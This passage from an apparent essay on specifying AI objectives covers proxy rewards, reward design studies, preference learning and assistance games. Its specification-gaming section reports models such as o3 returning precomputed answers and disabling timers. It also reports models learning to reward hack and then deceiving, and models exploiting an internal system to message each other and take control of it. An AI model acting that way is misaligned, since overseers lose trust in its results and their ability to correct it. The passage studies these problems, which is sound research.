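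| Speed | Care | Proxy (√*s*) | True value (√*s* + √*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy increases with every row of the table. The true value rises until the effort is evenly split, is back to its starting value at *s* = 8, and then drops quickly. Moving the last unit of effort raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

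A designer who tested a weak robot that never got past *s* = 5 would conclude that her formula worked, and for that robot it would. But a stronger robot with the same formula would leave her worse off than if she had never switched it on.

The loss also depends on how the two goods combine. If the true value were *s* + *c*, every split would be worth 10, so leaving care out of the function would cause no loss.

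Capping the score doesn't solve the problem, because an optimiser will still act to raise its chance of success, just as the coffee robot would break any amount of crockery to raise its chance slightly. Soares uses the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it keeps pouring in case there is a leak. The function also left out Mickey's wish that the broom "not try too hard".

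### When an omission must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete function is bound to end badly. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, and make these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. Raising any attribute uses up some of a shared budget, and no possible state exceeds the budget.
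- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's proxy rises with each attribute that it mentions, but it leaves out at least one.
- The robot changes the world gradually, and in the end pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

The paper first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. The last row of the table is an example.

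The lowest value might be tolerable. In the table, the loss can't exceed 1.08, because care can't fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. For each level of utility, there is a set of affordable states that are at least that good. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every level, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than that level. Every incomplete proxy then eventually drives utility to or below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't always compact, a robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without utility falling permanently.

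For example, let *k* be the condition of the kitchen, which can get worse indefinitely. Suppose the true value is √*s* + *k*, and each extra unit of speed *s* lowers *k* by one unit, so that *s* + *k* = 10. At *s* = 100 the true value is 10 − 90 = −80, and at *s* = 10,000 it is 100 − 9,990 = −9,890. If the true value were *s* + *k*, it would stay at 10 however fast the robot went. The feasible states worth at least 10 would then include ever higher speeds and ever worse kitchens, without limit, so the theorem's condition would fail.

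Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are often enough to meet the condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are sums of separate terms, and the cost of another unit never gets close to zero.

The shared budget is the most questionable assumption. A coffee robot has no use for the neighbour's roses, so they are safe even though its reward function doesn't mention them. The assumption is more realistic for a system with more ways to turn one resource into another. The theorem also concerns indefinite optimisation and gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

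A function can also go wrong because its designer added something to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for delivering coffee and then has to wait 1,000 steps for the next order. The designer adds 5 points for each step it spends next to the coffee jar, since it has to go there anyway. Standing by the jar for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, so the robot never delivers anything.

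### How well people write rewards

Experts make this mistake even on very small problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid. The grid had food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task was to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible.

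The experts had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer was 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added hints to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward that encoded the wrong behaviour for at least some positions of the food and water.

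One expert gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and −0.05 for being both. The agent adds up these rewards, so when the food and water are in opposite corners, it does best by staying at the water and never eating, even though the numbers seem reasonable as grades for each situation. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts had graded situations in this way, while only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate.

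Practitioners usually find such mistakes by trial and error. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it to design their latest reward function. But a reward function can do well in a trial because it happens to suit the learning algorithm. One reward function, defined by four numbers, had a total score between 87,000 and 102,000 when the algorithm's discount factor was 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

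The experts in the study made this mistake too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with some standard algorithm. One discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

### Goals compared with rewards

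Rewards are easy to get wrong. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether ordinary goals are safer when people who are not AI experts write them. Fifteen of them watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then had to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour. To give a goal, they ticked facts that should be true at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". To give a reward, they filled in a grid of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions.

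The study uses these definitions:

- An objective is correct if the behaviour in the video is an optimal way to pursue it.
- It is underspecified if other behaviours would be optimal too.
- It is overspecified if it allows only the behaviour in the video, but a shorter objective would do the same.

By this definition an objective can be underspecified even if its author would be happy with any of the behaviours it allows.

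Participants wrote correct rewards more often than correct goals. Their most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Rani and colleagues then ran two smaller follow-ups. In one, the videos showed when facts stopped being true. In the other, participants scored facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions.

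| Study | Objectives of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that showed facts becoming false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rewards probably did better in the main study partly because of how answers were marked. A reward counted as correct if it allowed the right behaviour, even if it allowed others as well. A reward of zero for everything therefore counts as correct for every video, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Without the underspecified answers, the score for rewards falls from 47% to 38%. The follow-ups suggest that the two methods are about equally hard to get right when people can see what changes.

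Participants still preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to write, and rewards took about 80% longer. Another 15 people picked which of three videos matched a given objective, and they were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards.

Participants also overspecified more often than they underspecified, which Rani and colleagues hadn't expected. This may be because the interface listed every relevant fact. Someone choosing from a list of seven facts is unlikely to forget one, but nobody can list everything that matters in a kitchen.

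### How well people read specifications

An advantage of exact specifications is that people can check them before the machine runs. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to the temporal operators described earlier. The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with rules for the blue team's robot, and had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a blue win, allowed blue to lose, or were impossible to follow.

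They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Writing the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation.

People tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to check every plan the rules allowed. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that called such specifications easy for humans to interpret, none of which had tested this on people other than its authors.

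Writing formulas may be even harder. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who used linear temporal logic and found that translating English into formulas was the most common source of errors.

So readers can overlook the case that matters even when a specification states exactly what it permits. Real engineers have more time and can use software to search for counterexamples, but somebody must also write a formal definition of a bad outcome for the software to use.

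### Specification gaming

A machine may find a case that everyone overlooked when specifying its goal. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means satisfying the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for collecting power-ups, so it learned to circle round collecting them and never finished the race. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which did find a way to score highly.

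Unlike the boat program, which had no concept of a race, recent language models often understand what people want from them and still game the specification. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned that, and disabled the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

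Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. On one task it planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only the methods the designer probably intended. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so these differences may be due to chance.

Measurements from 2026 show that reward hacking continued. Rogero (2026) collects several in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, including one from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and one from the software company Cursor. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of test results published by Anthropic, gives rates of reward hacking on coding problems that have no legitimate solution.

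| Model | Test | How often it cheated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST, a large set of software tasks | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| o3 | One AI research task | Eventually, in every run | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | Tried to in about 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successes used a known solution that it had looked up | Rogero |
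| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45%, or 37.5% when told not to | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20% when told not to | *Reward Hacking* |

Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible problem, so these rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use. METR found cheating over 43 times more common on its AI research tasks than on HCAST, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function on the research tasks. Rogero reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, although models' cheating methods have become more sophisticated.

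Gaming can make a test's result nearly meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was estimating the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success.

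Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the causes of specification gaming, in which a model scores well by doing something unintended. They built eight settings where this was possible. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty and the scoring program checked only that every answer had the right format. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.

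They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The training increased gaming by between 32% and 170%, relative to the earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with much of the training using coding problems. Giving models more time to reason also increased gaming slightly.

Instructions forbidding the specific trick in each setting reduced gaming in all but one of the models, and almost eliminated it in the sales setting. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could write these instructions only because they already knew the tricks. A designer who can list every trick in advance could just as well fix the scoring function.

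### A bad function or a badly learned one

When a machine does the wrong thing, we can often score its behaviour with the function to tell whether it followed a bad function or failed to learn a good one. The circling boat scored highly, so the function was at fault.

Rogero describes a different kind of case, in which researchers trained models to identify pneumonia from chest scans. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This is closer to the goal misgeneralisation mentioned earlier than to reward hacking, which is what Rogero calls it. The models had learned to detect something that went along with pneumonia in the training scans, and a score for correct diagnoses would not have rewarded their errors on the unfamiliar ones.

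Soares gives the example of human evolution, which selected only for passing on genes. People came to want love, good food and fun, which used to go along with passing on genes, but with birth control they can now pursue many of these without having children. Soares expects the same of a machine trained to maximise an objective. Its own goal will probably match the objective closely in training but may differ sharply once it has new options.

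The two problems can also occur together. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. Its cheating there is evidence that it had learned to cheat during training, where a flawed scoring function presumably rewarded it. The habit then carried over to tasks whose instructions told it not to cheat. Rogero cites an experiment that gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and more so as training continued.

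A flawed function in training may have even wider effects. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One partial remedy was to tell the models during training that reward hacking was allowed, so that hacking didn't teach them to disobey.

After someone corrects a flawed function, the machine may still pursue the wrong goal it learned from the old version, and reading the new function won't reveal this. Soares wants researchers to be able to look inside a trained system and check what goal it is pursuing.

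### When an incomplete function is good enough

An incomplete function is not always dangerous. In the speed-and-care example, stopping anywhere before *s* = 8 leaves the designer better off than she was. Even o3 gamed only 0.7% of its runs on METR's larger set of tasks, and METR called the cheating it saw fairly harmless because it was easy to notice. Incomplete objectives can work well if the optimisation is limited, or if people correct the objectives along the way.

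Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give mathematical support for this view. One remedy is for the robot to leave everything that the proxy omits exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy assigns the right value to the attributes it includes. But this can be very restrictive. In the speed-and-care example, the robot couldn't change anything, because all ten units of effort were already in use. It is also hard to tell a robot to preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down.

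Another remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This can't help if the robot might give up a huge amount of care for a tiny gain in speed, because the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. They prove that if the designer always rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small enough steps will make her better off.

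At *s* = 2 and *c* = 8, a little more speed is worth about 0.35 per unit of effort and a little more care about 0.18, so the designer should reward only speed. At *s* = 5 both are worth about 0.22, and she should stop the robot. With more attributes, this method can fail to reach the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies does reach it. At each stage, the designer rewards only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the robot holds all the others fixed.

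A person only has to know what she would most like more of at the moment, which is much easier than writing down her whole utility function. If she forgot about care at the start, she may still manage, because she will remember it when cups break.

But she must notice the damage before she is worse off than when she started. That gives her six days if the robot moves one unit of effort a day, and six minutes if it moves one a minute. The robot must also let her change the proxy. Soares notes that a system which expects a lower score after being switched off has a reason to prevent it. Designers could make the expected score the same whether or not it is switched off, but the system would then have no reason to keep the switch working and might accept an update that removed the switch.

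Developers also need to be able to see the damage. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. METR thinks that using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function, and then repairing them, may be more reliable.

A capable optimiser may find new flaws faster than people can repair them. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models spent over two months in 2026 exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of it. OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in July. It fixed the flaws and continued the training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

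## Learning the function from people

If a utility function is too large to write down, and a machine finds its flaws faster than people can repair them, the designer might have the machine infer the function from people's choices. Most people find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give either one a number. Companies already train chatbots this way, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

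### Fitting a score to choices

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers, *a* and *b*, to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a function *u* that gives each answer a score. They assume that a person picks *a* over *b* with probability σ(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
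4. They train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time.

Developers call the fitted function a reward model, and it is as exact as one written by hand. It gives one number to every possible answer, including answers nobody has compared. The designer didn't have to choose the numbers, but she can't easily check them. A chatbot can also game this score like any other.

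The gaps also measure how reliably people choose, not how much they care. The gap will be large if nearly everybody slightly prefers an answer with better punctuation, but only 0.2 if people split 55 to 45 over an answer that affects somebody's health.

### When the data leave out the context

Suppose a robot learns which drink to serve by offering its owner two at a time. In the mornings, which make up 60% of the occasions, she likes coffee best, then herbal tea, then water. In the evenings she likes herbal tea best, then water, then coffee. The robot records her choices but not the time of day.

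We can summarise her preferences with the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a drink one point for each drink it beats. Over 100 occasions, the points are:

| Drink | 60 mornings | 40 evenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Herbal tea | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Water | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks options by their Borda count if its data include every pair equally often. With water set at 0, the fitted scores here are 1.24 for coffee and 1.55 for herbal tea, so the robot always serves herbal tea, which is the wrong drink 60% of the time.

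The fitted function also predicts that she will choose coffee over herbal tea 42% of the time, but she does so 60% of the time. More data won't correct this, because no single set of scores fits her choices. A robot that recorded the time of day could learn two sets and always serve the right drink.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as the time of day, the chooser's identity or the instructions the chooser received. If hidden context adds independent random error of the same kind to every option, the fitted scores still rank options by their average utility (under a mild technical condition). Ordinary lapses of attention may be like this, but the time of day isn't, because it favours some drinks over others.

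One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer Americans pay for college. Suppose 20% of users are poor, and the information has a utility of 10 for each of them and −1 for everyone else. Including it has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of users vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

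They also prove that no method can always recover the average utilities from comparisons alone. For example, two robot owners may give identical answers even if evening coffee keeps one awake all night and only tastes wrong to the other.

When the hidden context is who is choosing, people may also gain by lying. Suppose the table describes 60 coffee drinkers and 40 tea drinkers instead of mornings and evenings. If the coffee drinkers pretend to prefer water to herbal tea, coffee still gets 120 points, but herbal tea falls to 80 and water rises to 100, so coffee wins.

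### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a probability distribution of scores for each option instead of one score. A wide distribution is a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge that option.

They tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. People had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model was not given the criterion used for each comparison. One version of the method still detected this hidden context. It estimated that the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when trained on only the helpfulness data, 77% on only the harmlessness data and 53% on both.

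The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions:

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
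| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using a very low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution, which penalizes answers that some people would rate very badly. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. These figures describe reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

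This kind of caution wouldn't help the drinks robot. Coffee is sometimes her last choice and herbal tea never is, so a cautious robot would still serve herbal tea every morning. The wide distribution for coffee would at least give the designer a reason to look for what was missing.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) find a similar problem in combining moral views. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade that can save either a patient or a store of insulin. Whether the insulin would save more lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot can't predict well. They propose giving less weight to a judgment based on consequences when the robot can't predict those consequences. But if the weights differ between actions, the robot may choose the patient even when every moral view favours the insulin. Szabo and Modgil think this can be reasonable,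 and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. It might be simpler to include the doubt about the blockade in the robot's probabilities instead of changing the weights.

### Telling goals from mistakes

So far the owner has always chosen what she likes best. But people make mistakes, so a machine that learns from their behaviour has to separate what they want from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine can't do this from behaviour alone.

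They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. Suppose the owner sometimes drinks coffee late at night and then sleeps badly. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing what she does | As badly as possible |
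| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To sleep well, though she also enjoys coffee | Sensibly, except when a craving gets the better of her |

Behaviour alone can't show that the last explanation is right, though most of us would pick it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because their result already assumes complete information about what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour, and the machine would need a reason to treat them as true.

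Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The first three explanations are about as short as any can be, because a few lines of code turn a description of her behaviour into any of them. The fourth also has to specify how strong her cravings are and when she has them. For any sensible explanation, another of about the same length reverses both her goals and her planning, so that she wants to sleep badly and is bad at achieving that.

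Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the first three.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope a few simple ones will be enough for a machine to learn the rest. They describe one promising attempt, in which the machine starts by assuming that people are nearly rational and then adjusts its model of their planning to fit what they do.

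The formula behind reward models already assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. If developers assumed the opposite, they could fit the same choices equally well by reversing the sign of every score. The usual assumption is far more plausible, but it makes a regular mistake look like a preference. If the owner gives in to late coffee on most nights, the robot will conclude that she wants it.

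### Treating a written reward as evidence

A machine can also learn from a reward function that the designer has written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. If she leaves something out of the function, the machine doesn't take that to mean it is unimportant.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, and forgets that the robot might one day meet lava. They assume that she is more likely to write a particular reward the better it works in the environment she had in mind:

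probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

The number *β* represents her skill. If *β* is 1, she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write a reward that produces behaviour worth 3 to her as one that produces behaviour worth 1.

The robot infers what she wants from what she wrote. Suppose it considers three possible values for a step on lava: −10, 0 and 10. Her test maps contain no lava, so all three values lead to the same behaviour there. If they were equally likely before the robot considered what she wrote, they still are afterwards. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximised the average would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst value it considers possible.

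In simulations, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and the designer had fitted her reward to raw sensor readings from grass, dirt and the target. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted every square into one of these three types. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because it had to find a reward that matched behaviour planned on the sorted map and estimate its uncertainty about that reward.

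A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar cases instead. They use a simple model of the designer's mistakes and leave systematic errors to later work. Some experts in Booth and colleagues' study made this kind of error when they graded each situation and forgot that the rewards would add up.

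### Machines that stay unsure

An assistance game extends this idea to everything a person does. A person and a robot try to maximise the same function, but only the person knows what it is. Benavoli and colleagues take three principles behind the idea from Russell: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

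*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that finding the best behaviour in such a game reduces to the familiar problem of planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's goal, and the robot only has to track how likely each goal is. The person may choose actions partly to teach the robot, such as picking up a mug to show that she wants coffee, and a good robot will interpret them with this in mind.

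Russell's main hope for such robots is that they will let people stop them. Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth 10 to its owner if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't. It can act at once or let her decide, and if she stops it, the result is worth 0. The values of these options depend on how sure the robot is and how often she decides wrongly:

| Chance that she likes the plan | Chance that she decides wrongly | Value of acting at once | Value of letting her decide |
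|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 30% | 9 | 6.5 |

If she never makes mistakes, letting her decide is always at least as good as ignoring her. If she does make mistakes, a robot that is very sure of itself does better by ignoring her, as in the last row. Benavoli and colleagues prove both points in a model where the robot learns from her choices. They show that if she makes mistakes, the robot must track its uncertainty about her utility function to stay under her control. An ordinary reward model, which gives each option a single score, doesn't track that uncertainty.

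Assistance games used to be practical only for toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments had around ten or fewer possible goals, and extends the method to problems with about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both the person and the assistant to learn nearly optimal behaviour.

### What the designer still has to fix

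All these methods learn from evidence, but the designer first has to decide which functions the machine will consider and how it should expect people to make mistakes:

| Method | Evidence | Functions the machine considers | Assumption about mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Choices between pairs | One score for each option | People choose less reliably when the scores are close |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward | Weighted sums of chosen features | The written reward works fairly well where the designer tested it |
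| Assistance game | Everything a person does | A set of possible goals | A model of how a person with each goal behaves |

Even 10^400 goals are a fixed set. About 1,329 yes-or-no questions are enough to tell them all apart, and if the owner cares about something that none of those questions covers, no amount of evidence will reveal it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about their own method. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour, for example, probably none of the functions it considers will be close to the true one.

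If the right function isn't among those a machine considers, the machine can still become very sure of a wrong one. The drinks robot would grow more certain about herbal tea with every comparison, and a robot that is nearly certain has little reason to let its owner overrule it.

Spizzirri objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. A person who can't rank some of her options doesn't have one.

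Even so, the designer's task is much smaller than before. She can use the same assumptions about mistakes for many people and goals, and test them by checking how well they predict choices the machine hasn't seen. She can also include functions that depend on the time of day without knowing which of them is right, though she still has to realize that the time of day might matter.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

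Researchers have used the same methods to work out what language models themselves prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, then estimated an average utility and a spread for each outcome.

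The larger the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference loop, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

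Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues derived this rate by fitting curves to many choices, and they note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

When a model had no clear preference, it often picked the same letter whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, which makes their utility functions fit better. But when the only allowed answers are "A" and "B", a model can't indicate that it is unable to compare the options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also lets models answer that two values are equally good or that the choice depends on the circumstances.

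These preferences hold under some changes of wording but not others. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or rephrased the request. But *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports 1,640 answers to each of two logically equivalent versions of a decision, and the models chose option B 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second. A utility function gives equivalent descriptions of an outcome the same number, so it can't explain this difference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites earlier work in which small changes of phrasing moved models' answers by more than the differences in preference that the researchers wanted to measure.

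Wording also affects people's answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a classic experiment in which people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities were the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reworded questions like those people answer when they rate chatbots. The ratings changed by 17.7 points out of 100 on average, but the survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of questions. It also found that only about 13% of participants changed any rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

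### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that AI developers should not treat values as preferences to satisfy. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values" and use preferences as a substitute. They object to three assumptions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had earlier called "preferentist": that preferences represent people's values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI to data about preferences makes it safe. Smart and colleagues found the 94 papers by looking for work that cites four well-known papers, at least three of which are about learning from human feedback, so their sample was likely to lean heavily on preferences.

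Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can specify a complete utility function for the real world. Someone buying a product might care about its price, safety, beauty and dozens of other things, many of which she couldn't name, and no computer could evaluate every combination. But a function doesn't have to list every combination, as the car-rental example showed. The values people can't name are a more serious problem for anyone writing a function by hand. Heylighen accepts that AI may eventually make better decisions than people, but only if we stop trying to program its values explicitly.

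Kanwal and Tran argue that there is no fixed target to learn. People have passing wants, practical goals, commitments and deeper values, which change over time and can conflict. Asking about a preference can help to create it, and so can using an AI system every day. A robot whose only aim is to satisfy its owner's preferences could therefore succeed by getting her to want whatever is easiest to provide. Kanwal and Tran would instead control how AI changes people's preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and nobody would be manipulated. This would require defining "endorse" and "manipulate" precisely enough for a machine to use.

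*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a set of non-negotiable standards that come before anyone's preferences, and accepts that these would rule out many things people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected negotiate the standards. Both proposals offer a way to deal with harmful preferences, which a reward model learns along with the rest.

Defenders of utility functions can point to a case where learning one worked well. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asked people to compare the results of different ways of allocating donor hearts, rather than individual decisions about who should get one. About 40 comparisons per function were enough to learn accurate utility functions that were weighted sums of features. Participants also explained their choices in words, but using language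 models to take account of these explanations did not improve predictions of new choices. A computer then found an allocation policy that achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current American policy.

Those two percentages come from the learned function, so they don't independently show that the new policy is better. Also, nobody designed the current policy to maximise that function. But the study answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from, at least for a question like this one, where participants compared a limited set of measurable results that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

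## Giving the goal in ordinary language

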